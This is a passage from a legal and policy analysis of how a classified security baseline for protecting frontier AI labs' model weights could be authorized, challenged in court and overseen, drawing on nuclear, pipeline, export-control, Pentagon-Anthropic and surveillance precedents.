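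The secret guidance raises a different problem, because an agency generally can't avoid public comment by putting a binding requirement in a document it calls guidance. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose requirements through a nuclear plant's license, give the plant the details, and withhold safeguards information from everyone else under the Atomic Energy Act. A regulator for AI labs would have none of these advantages unless Congress provided them.

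Mothers for Peace also challenged the secrecy. When Diablo Canyon's owner wanted to store used fuel in dry casks, the NRC refused to consider terrorism in its environmental review. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit found the refusal unreasonable. The court reasoned that security concerns might limit what the commission could publish but didn't excuse it from doing the analysis.

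The NRC then did the analysis and withheld the attack scenarios. The group asked for a closed hearing to examine the sensitive material, and the commission refused. In 2011 the same court upheld that decision too. People who live near a data center, or who fear the misuse of a stolen model, would therefore probably have no right to see a secret baseline, even in a closed hearing, unless Congress created one.

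### A secret order shown to the firm

On 7 May 2021 criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. That July it ordered the most important operators to adopt specific defenses. It shared the text of the directive with the operators but withheld it from the public as sensitive security information.

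Companies complained that the measures were too rigid for the computers that run pumps and valves. In July 2022 TSA replaced most of them with required outcomes, such as separating those computers from office networks and controlling who could log in. Each company had to write a plan for achieving the outcomes and get TSA's approval. Because the requirement no longer listed specific defenses, TSA stopped treating it as sensitive and posted it online, while the companies' plans stayed confidential. It would be harder to do this with a design basis threat, because the sensitive part is the description of the attacker.

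TSA can act quickly because Congress has authorized the agency's administrator to issue a directive without notice or comment if he or she finds that transport security requires it immediately. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it.

TSA issued a similar cybersecurity directive for railways in October 2022, this time with a public text, and kept renewing it. US subsidiaries of Canadian National challenged it in court, arguing that a threat lasting for years was not an emergency that justified skipping public comment. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected their challenge in *Grand Trunk v. TSA*, finding that a continuing threat could still require immediate action. In November 2024, before the ruling, TSA had proposed an ordinary regulation to replace the directives.

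A passenger, John Gilmore, brought the best-known case about a secret TSA directive. On 4 July 2002 he tried to fly from Oakland and then San Francisco without showing identification. Airline staff variously described the identification requirement as a government rule, a law and company policy. One security employee told him the requirement was in directives he couldn't see, which changed as often as weekly and differed between airports.

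In *Gilmore v. Gonzales*, Gilmore argued that the government couldn't punish him for breaking a law it wouldn't show him. The Ninth Circuit ordered the government to hand over the directive, which the judges read in private, without his lawyers. Paez (2006) wrote for the court that Gilmore had adequate notice, because he had learned about the policy and how to comply with it from staff and a sign. The judges found the directive's instructions to airline staff clear, and noted that a passenger who refused to comply couldn't board but faced no criminal penalty.

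Gilmore's lawyers, Goldstein and Harrison, stressed in their petition to the Supreme Court that the government had already acknowledged the directive and what it supposedly required. Publishing it would apparently have revealed little. The court declined to hear the case in January 2007.

*Gilmore* helps supporters of a secret baseline, but a lab would be more like the airlines, which had to carry out the directive and could read it. A lab would therefore have better notice than Gilmore did. It could also face millions of dollars in fines or an order to stop training, and courts expect clearer rules when the penalties are heavier. A baseline that required "appropriate" protection against "advanced" attackers might be too vague to support a large fine, even if every engineer at the lab had read it.

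Restrictions on who can read the baseline could cause the same problem. In the invented example of the cooling technicians, a government reviewer stopped the lab's cleared staff from telling its engineers to limit the health data that servers send out. If the government then fined the lab because the encryption keys had leaked through that data, a judge would have good reason to cancel the fine.

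### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 was also secret but shown to the firm. Commerce sent it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company it needs a license for particular exports. According to Just Security, Commerce doesn't publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China.

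Anthropic was free to announce that it had received the letter, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). But Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Reuters soon obtained a copy. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relayed Reuters' report that Commerce feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

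The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries.

Both grounds have problems. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software generally wasn't one. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power. The regulation is also about particular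 countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign citizen.

Anthropic's customers felt the effects of an order they hadn't seen. One of them, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion couldn't rely on the usual rules about public comment and judicial review, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

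No court ruled on the export controls. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that four days later Commerce wrote that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a license any longer. Legion then dropped its suit, according to a notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

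The case would probably have ended anyway. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, dismissed an earlier export dispute as moot after the State Department stopped refusing a company's license applications. An agency can therefore issue a secret order on doubtful authority, get what it wants and withdraw the order before a judge rules on its legality. A baseline would last for years, so a lab would have much more time to challenge it.

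### A public order based on secret evidence

In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind farm projects near a Navy training range in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, raised security concerns, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The government didn't show the company any of its evidence.

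In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court said the company had a right to know what the government planned to do, to see the unclassified evidence and to reply to it. It didn't require the government to disclose classified evidence, and it didn't question the president's judgment that Ralls's purchase was a threat.

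The court applied similar reasoning in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". Garcia (2026), writing for the court, held that because the listing harmed Hesai's reputation and legal position, the department should have shown the company the unclassified material and let it respond before making a final decision.

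A firm may sometimes be entitled to an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or to have a lawyer with a clearance see it. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered these options for an Oregon charity that the Treasury had linked to terrorism. The charity still lost, because the court thought they wouldn't have changed the result.

These cases concern decisions about one company. The Constitution generally doesn't require a hearing before the government makes a rule for a whole industry, so a lab would have no obvious due process right to see the intelligence behind a general baseline. But with perhaps half a dozen frontier labs, a rule for the industry could be hard to distinguish from a decision about individual companies. A lab would have a much stronger due process claim if the government used secret evidence to decide that it had failed to comply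 or needed stricter protection than its rivals.

### The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can go wrong when a company doesn't see the case against it. Anthropic's terms barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, and it refused.

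On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. He relied on a 2010 statute covering the Pentagon's national security systems and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

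Anthropic learned of the formal designation on 4 March and sued five days later. It wrote in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it didn't receive the full determination until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). The two statutes led to two sets of cases. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other measures before a trial judge in California.

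Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the 2010 statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system.

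The Pentagon's whole explanation was a four-page memo. Its main argument was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model doesn't change on its own. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped pressing the point. Lin, citing *Ralls*, concluded that the company could easily have corrected this misunderstanding if it had seen the memo first.

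The government had little reason to withhold the memo, since it later filed the entire record on the court's public docket. Even if some of the reasons had been classified, Anthropic's cleared staff could probably have read them, because the company had held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon granted after 18 months of vetting.

Lin accepted that the government can sometimes act first and explain later, such as in a real emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't show Anthropic the memo.

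The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering in military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's constitutional arguments.

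CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Before Lin issued her final ruling, the government had appealed her March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit.

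The two courts applied different statutes, so both decisions can stand for now. A lab that challenged a baseline could expect judges to defer to officials on how dangerous a foreign intelligence service is, but to examine more closely whether the officials had misunderstood the lab's own technology. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would offer only modest support for a baseline, because the Pentagon was deciding what to allow in its own systems. The government needs more legal authority to tell a private company how to run its commercial servers than to refuse to buy from it.

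### An order the firm may not mention

The US government already gives some companies orders that they can't discuss. The FBI can demand customer records through a national security letter and forbid the recipient to disclose the letter. In 2007 the government secretly directed Yahoo to help with surveillance of foreign targets. Yahoo fought the order, was threatened with a fine of $250,000 a day, and lost on appeal in 2008. The court published its decision the next year without naming Yahoo, which couldn't confirm its role until 2013.

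A ban on speaking raises a First Amendment problem that the other arrangements mostly avoid. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the FBI had to justify its gag orders to a judge if the recipient objected. Congress later wrote a similar procedure into law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2017 because the restrictions were narrow and a judge could review them. A permanent gag on every lab, with no way to challenge it, would be much harder to defend.

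Keeping a baseline's existence secret would also be hard to justify. The government could classify the description of the attacker while letting labs acknowledge that they had to meet a baseline, as nuclear plants do. Hiding the baseline itself would be useful only if foreign intelligence services didn't already assume that the labs had one, and it would stop a lab from explaining its spending to investors or complaining to Congress.

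Britain's surveillance law shows how hard it is to hide a secret order to a company. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a notice ordering a communications company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company can't reveal it without permission. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice requiring access to users' encrypted backups worldwide. Two weeks later Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. It didn't mention a notice, but the reason was easy to guess.

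Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case and the names of the parties secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, however, the *Financial Times* reported a new notice limited to British users.

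Britain used its power to make data easier for the state to reach. A security baseline would instead help protect model weights from theft, so a lab would be less likely to fight a secret order to adopt one. The lab might still have to change its products in ways that customers noticed, such as slowing large downloads, and it would then have to refuse to explain the change or mislead customers about it.

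Canada has proposed something much closer to a secret security baseline. Bill C-8 would let the federal cabinet order operators of vital systems, including banks, pipelines, telephone networks and nuclear plants, to take specific measures to protect their computers. An operator could disclose an order or its contents only as needed to comply. Companies could face penalties of up to C$15 million. AI labs are not on the bill's list of vital services, though the cabinet could add to it.

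Bill C-26, an earlier version of C-8, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The government introduced C-8 that June, and a House of Commons committee took it up in the autumn. Under a general law that Canada adopted in 2024, a judge reviewing such an order could consider evidence that the company can't see and appoint a cleared lawyer to protect the company's interests. Providing for such a lawyer would be a useful addition to any American law on secret baselines, because a judge who hears only from the government can easily miss a technical mistake like the one in the Pentagon's memo.

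### The authority a binding baseline would need

The president couldn't create a binding baseline for labs simply by ordering one. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Executive Order 14409, with its disclaimer about licensing, doesn't fill the gap. The disclaimer doesn't give labs much protection either, because the White House included the usual provision that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A lab therefore couldn't sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer, and a later president could delete it. What matters is which powers agencies already have:

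| Source of power | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Make good security a condition of sending weights abroad or sharing them with foreign staff | Wouldn't clearly cover weights that stay in the United States with American staff |
| Defense Production Act | Give government orders priority and demand information from companies | No clear power to set lasting security standards |
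| Government contracts | Include a classified description of the attacker | A lab can refuse the contract |
| A new statute | Cover every frontier lab | Congress has to pass it |

Export controls come closest to a usable power, because sending stolen model weights to Beijing is an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of some model weights and attaching security conditions to approvals for certain data centers. The Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. A lab could argue that export controls let Commerce regulate the exports the lab chooses to make, but not how it guards servers inside the United States. Horizon points out that neither of the June 2026 directives gave a role to the Commerce bureau that runs export controls.

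President Biden used the Defense Production Act in a 2023 order that made developers report how they protected their model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the same act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Requiring a company to withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service would go further than requiring a report or even a product.

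Contracts are the safest route legally. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require public comment on rules about contracts, and a lab that signs has agreed to the terms. But the government would have to negotiate the contracts. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, similarly said that the administration has to put NSPM-11's new contract terms into effect company by company.

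A baseline that covered every frontier lab would therefore need a new law, and a vague one might not be enough. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A requirement that could delay the most valuable products in the economy would probably count as such a decision. The NRC, by comparison, works under an unusually broad law. The D.C. Circuit remarked on how much Congress had left to the agency's judgment when it upheld, in 1968, the rule that plants needn't defend against enemies of the United States.

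A law for AI labs would have to settle several things that the courts would otherwise decide:

- which developers it covers, and who decides;
- whether the agency can require labs to withstand a described attacker, including a foreign state;
- which parts of the description the agency may withhold, and from whom;
- how covered labs can comment on a secret draft;
- how long a lab has to comply after it receives the final version;
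- whether a lab can show the requirement to its lawyers, insurers and foreign subsidiaries;
- how a judge would review it, and whether a cleared lawyer could speak for the lab.

The agency might try to skip public comment by arguing that protecting labs from foreign spies is a military or foreign affairs function. But courts read the exception for such functions narrowly and could doubt that it covers the security of a private company's commercial servers, so an explicit exemption would be safer.

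Congress could adapt the FRONTIER Act by adding a clause that let the Commerce Department, which would write the bill's public requirements, also issue a protected annex describing the attacker. The department would have to show the annex to every covered developer and hear their objections in a closed session. The public rule would state the duty to withstand that attacker and the penalties for failing, so everyone could read in general terms what the law required of the labs. The government couldn't lawfully penalize a lab for ignoring an annex it had never received.

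## Who can check a standard the public cannot read

A judge would review a secret baseline only if somebody sued over it. Routine checking would fall to people whose jobs give them access to classified information, who would then have to tell the public something useful without revealing what they read. The United States has several such groups, and Britain has a parliamentary committee with somewhat different powers.

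| Overseer | What it may see | What it can compel | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Nearly all the agencies' work | Testimony and documents, from agencies or companies | Even classified material, after a vote that the president can contest |
| GAO | Agency records, with limits on intelligence work | Most agency records, but a company's only if a law or agreement gives it access | Reports, after agencies check them for secrets |
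| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Documents from companies, by subpoena | Unclassified reports and summaries |
| Classification appeals panel | The disputed document | Declassification, unless the president overrules it | The parts it releases |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counterterrorism | Nothing from companies unless the attorney general issues a subpoena | Unclassified reports |
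| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Agency records, unless a minister refuses | Information from the agencies | Reports, after the prime minister removes harmful details |

Most of these powers apply to agencies rather than companies, so an overseer could read the whole baseline and still struggle to find out whether any lab met it.

### Congress

Members of Congress can read classified information without a clearance, and the law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. An NSA description of the attackers would probably count as an intelligence activity, but enforcing a baseline built on it against private labs probably wouldn't. The commerce committees would be more likely to oversee enforcement. Unless the committees worked together, none of them would check both the intelligence behind the baseline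 and how it was applied to the labs' servers.

The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records shows how little a well-informed member of Congress can do alone. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, knew about the program and warned in 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law, but they couldn't say what it was. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told Wyden at a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't correct it in public, and most people learned of the program from Edward Snowden's leaks that June.

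A senator who thought the baseline assumed too weak an attacker would be in much the same position. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their colleagues can still punish them, for example by removing them from the committee.

Committees can do thorough work when enough members want it. The Senate committee spent five years investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners and published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014. But five years is a long time in AI. The CIA's inspector general also found that agency staff had improperly searched the committee's computer files during the investigation.

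### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO found the problems in the NRC's 2003 revision, but the NRC is a civilian regulator, and a baseline from the NSA would be harder to audit. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence also generally denies GAO access to the agencies' intelligence analysis. GAO might therefore see how a regulator used an assessment of foreign hackers without seeing the assessment itself. Congress could reduce this problem by having a civilian regulator hold the record of how officials turned the intelligence into requirements.

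Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, so they have fewer problems with access. They can also be easier to remove. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons the law required. That September a judge ruled the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials.

An analyst who thinks officials have weakened the attacker assumed in the standard can complain to an inspector general. The law has a special route for sending "urgent concerns" about classified matters to the intelligence committees, but it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Officials could easily treat a dispute over how many attackers to assume as a difference of that kind. A law on secret baselines could explicitly let analysts send such disputes to Congress.

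### The people who review secrecy

Anyone can ask an agency to declassify a particular document and, if it refuses, appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members come from several departments, the National Archives and the White House. It has often released material that agencies wanted to withhold, though appeals can take years. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, can also order an agency to declassify information it had no proper reason to classify.

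These reviewers decide whether a document should be secret, so they could correctly keep a baseline classified even if it was far too weak. They would also have little to review if officials issued the baseline as protected unclassified information so that engineers could read it, because the panel doesn't hear appeals about that kind of information.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programs. In 2014 it examined the classified record of the phone program and reported publicly that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference. Officials had said the program was valuable, and outsiders couldn't have tested that claim.

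Only one of the board's five seats is now filled. President Trump removed two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in early 2025. A trial judge found the removals unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that decision during the appeal. The Supreme Court has since ruled in another case that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The board's own case was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) wrote about it in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

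With fewer than three members, the board can't open or close projects, though its staff can continue work it has already approved, The Record reports. LeBlanc said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the remaining member, Beth Williams, can issue statements only in her own name. In 2017, when the board also had only one member, it couldn't send Congress its twice-yearly reports, according to emails described in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

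The board still publishes, and in April 2026 it released a staff report supporting the government's powers under Section 702, the law that lets agencies make American technology companies hand over foreigners' communications. Wyden objected that the only remaining member was a former Trump appointee, while a spokesperson said the staff was following rules the full board had adopted in 2024 (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)). The report may be sound, but nobody on the board was in a position to dissent.

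Even a full board would be poorly suited to checking a security baseline for AI labs. The law limits it to counterterrorism, and a baseline against Chinese spies is counterintelligence. Its job is to protect privacy and civil liberties, so it would also be better at judging how a lab vets its staff than whether the model weights are safe from theft.

### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. It oversees GCHQ, including the National Cyber Security Centre. It could therefore examine a baseline that the center had written, but it has no power to demand records from a lab.

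The government has considerable control over the committee. The prime minister nominates its members, though Parliament appoints them. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from the committee's reports after consulting it. In 2018 the committee abandoned an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government wouldn't let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. It sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public didn't see it until the following July, well after a general election.

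The committee marks each deletion in its public reports with asterisks, a practice American agencies could copy. Readers can see where something is missing, and if asterisks replace the number of attackers, for example, they at least know that the committee saw a number.

### What the public learns about nuclear plants

The NRC must run a mock attack at each nuclear plant at least every three years and report the results to Congress annually, in classified and public versions. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC carried out 23 of these inspections in 2012, 22 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Eleven inspections found deficiencies, which included 19 findings of low significance, one of greater significance and three minor violations. In one exercise, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete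 set of vital equipment in simulation.

A resident near a plant can learn from the public figures that the tests aren't a formality, since nearly half found something wrong, but not which plant lost its equipment or how. More importantly, the figures omit the size of the attack. If the NRC reduced the number of attackers from eight to five (invented numbers), more plants would probably pass, and security would appear to have improved.

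Critics complained that plants had to keep only ten security officers on duty. The industry answered that the country's 65 sites employed more than 5,000 in all, or about 75 per site across several shifts. Here too, outsiders cannot judge from either figure whether there are enough guards, because they don't know how many attackers the guards have to stop.

GAO's public reports include information that counts leave out. For its 2006 audit, GAO observed three mock attacks and found that a lapse in secrecy at one of them might have helped the guards by revealing the planned scenario. A plant can therefore pass partly because its guards know the scenario in advance. GAO put further details in a classified version of the report and said publicly that this version existed.

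Some decisions become public only through leaks. In January 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) split 2–2, with one seat vacant, on a staff proposal to give more capabilities to the hypothetical attacker that reactors must be able to defend against, so the proposal failed. The Congressional Research Service attributes its account of the vote to news reports. Officials can also defend themselves by citing secret studies. Former NRC chairman Nils Diaz said unreleased studies confirmed that an aircraft was unlikely to damage a reactor's core and cause a dangerous release of radiation. Critics couldn't check what size of aircraft the studies had assumed.

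### The gaps in the June 2026 order

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in Tech Policy Press that Executive Order 14409 lacked this kind of oversight. She said the order required no unclassified summary for Congress, gave GAO no role, and provided no way to obtain the classified benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Her complaint was about tests of AI models' capabilities, but the same agencies might also write a security baseline.

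She is right about reports to Congress. The White House's order does not instruct anyone to report the results to Congress or the public.

The order doesn't mention GAO either, but this matters less because GAO's powers come from statutes, so a congressional committee could request an audit without the president's permission. The limits on GAO's access to intelligence work would be a bigger obstacle than the omission, particularly if the NSA treated the benchmark as an intelligence matter.

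Her claim about freedom of information goes too far, since a president can't repeal the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy is already using that law to seek the unclassified framework. But she is probably right in practice about the benchmark itself. The act exempts properly classified records, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities.

The order lacks a duty to report, so oversight depends on somebody using the powers to ask questions, most of which still exist. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds, so the agencies may not have to explain the program to Congress to get new money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is accountable, since three agencies share responsibility for the benchmark. Each agency also answers to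 a different inspector general.

Even before this order, NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. But NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published some assessments of models, and Hickok cites news that, within days of the order, the administration asked it to stop. If that is correct, the public lost information it had been getting, which is arguably worse than the lack of a transparency provision in the agreements.

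### The proposed GAO audit

Section 321 of the House of Representatives' proposed *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have GAO examine the labs' security directly. GAO would have a year to report on the physical, digital and other measures that protect the weights of "highly capable AI models", whether those measures are enough to prevent theft, and what Congress should do.

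The proposal is a long way from becoming law. Cybersecurity Dive reported that lawmakers had introduced it, but it was a discussion draft with no bill number. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). That bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Ripon Advance's account of it mentions private audits and incident reports but no GAO study, though a short news article could easily omit one.

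Section 321 also gives GAO no right to enter a lab or read its records. GAO could interview willing companies and look at what agencies already held, but a lab with poor security would have a good reason to decline. By contrast, the draft would give private auditors "sufficient access to company materials" from large developers, according to the sponsors' summary. Adding GAO to that clause would fix most of the problem.

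The section requires only one report and doesn't specify whether it would be public. A single audit could still be very useful as a starting point, because nobody outside the labs reliably knows how secure they are. GAO could publish the general findings and send Congress a classified list of each lab's weaknesses, much as it did for nuclear plants.

### Between full secrecy and full publication

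Governments can also build some disclosure into the standard itself. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes several ways to do this for the administration's model-testing framework in De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. She points out that export controls have long had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. Here is what different outsiders could check if officials applied such ideas to a security baseline:

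| Design | A citizen | An investor | A rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule with a secret annex | That labs have a duty to stop a described attacker | Which labs the rule covers and what fines they risk | What the annex requires, if the rule covers that lab too |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Who read the standard and whether they thought it adequate | The same, but not whether a particular lab meets it | Whether the reviewers dealt with its objections |
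| Published compliance results | How many labs passed | Which labs passed, if the results give names | Roughly how its competitors did |
| Expiry date | Whether officials renewed the standard on time | When a lab's security costs might change | When to argue for changes |
| Delayed declassification | Whether an old standard was reasonable | Whether a lab's past spending suited the threat | Whether every lab had the same requirements |
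| Recorded reasons for departures | How often officials weakened the attacker, and broadly why | Whether cost has been holding the standard down | Whether a competitor's objection changed it, if cleared staff can read the record |

The NRC uses a public rule with a secret annex. The main weakness of this approach is that officials can change the annex without anyone outside noticing. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes completely if someone alters a single word. They would need to add random characters to the text first, or a spy could work out the numbers in the annex by trying likely ones until the code matched. Outsiders would then know when the annex changed, though not whether it had become stricter. When officials released an old version, anyone could confirm it was genuine.

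A British review shows how useful cleared outside reviewers can be. In 2016 the lawyer David Anderson and a small cleared team examined secret case studies of the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He reported publicly that the agencies had proved their case for three powers but not yet for the fourth, hacking in bulk. A similar review of a baseline could say that part of the attacker description was too weak without revealing which part. The reviewers would need a right to publish their conclusion and a fixed term, so that an agency could not replace a critical reviewer with a friendly one.

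Compliance results are harder to publish for AI labs than for nuclear plants because there are so few labs. Suppose six take a test and the government announces that four passed. Each lab knows its own result, so it can work out whether one or two of its five rivals failed. A thief learns that a third of the labs are weak. Investors would want names, which would help the thief even more. The government could wait to name a lab until it had fixed its weaknesses, but until then investors would be buying shares without knowing about them.

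An expiry date forces officials to reconsider the standard, but they may do so without telling the public what they know. Congress is now deciding whether to renew Section 702, a surveillance law in force until March 2027. In March 2026 the court that supervises the surveillance approved another year of it, and a senator says the court found major compliance problems. The government had 180 days to publish that ruling, and *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deadline passed on 13 September. The intelligence office agreed in October to handle EPIC's request for the ruling quickly, then stopped replying, and EPIC sued on 24 November.

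The same case shows the weakness of delayed declassification, which depends on an agency keeping a promise after public attention has faded. De Mooy suggests consequences for missed reports, including a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress, a public log of any waivers, and an end to the program's authority if the failures continue. Letting a security standard lapse would leave the weights less protected, though, so it would be better to keep the standard in force and freeze part of the agency's budget.

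Deciding how long to wait before release is also difficult. A hacking technique may be useless after three years, but the agent who reported it could still be in place after twenty. Officials could release the old description of the attacker and still withhold the intelligence behind it.

The best way to detect industry influence would be to require officials to record their reason each time they chose a weaker attacker than the analysts recommended. They would have to specify whether it was cost, feasibility, better intelligence or another agency taking over the defense. Officials would publish the totals and give cleared overseers the full record. Such a record would have shown why the NRC's commissioners removed two weapons in 2003.

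Officials might give vague reasons, or press analysts to soften their recommendations so that there is no departure to record. An overseer would therefore also need to see the analysts' early drafts. But if a public table showed that officials had made nine changes in three years, all of them to assume a weaker attacker, a member of Congress would have good reason to ask for those drafts.

### Relying on a few people to do the reading

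Critics of secret rules object that these arrangements depend on the diligence of a few cleared people, who have other work. Nobody else can tell when they neglect this task. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize war with Iraq, any senator could read the full intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons, about 90 pages. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six had read past the five-page summary. Even fewer would probably read a technical description of how spies steal model weights.

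Adding overseers helps only if they work independently. If each has a 30% chance of noticing that officials have weakened the attacker the standard assumes, the chance that at least one of three independent overseers notices is about 66% (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>). If all three rely on the same NSA briefing, the chance could be little better than 30%.

Outsiders can look for flaws in a public standard without asking permission, but they can't do this with a secret baseline. Supporters of secrecy can point out that published documents also go unread. The Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in the public code of OpenSSL, free software that protected a large share of the world's websites, before someone outside the project found it.

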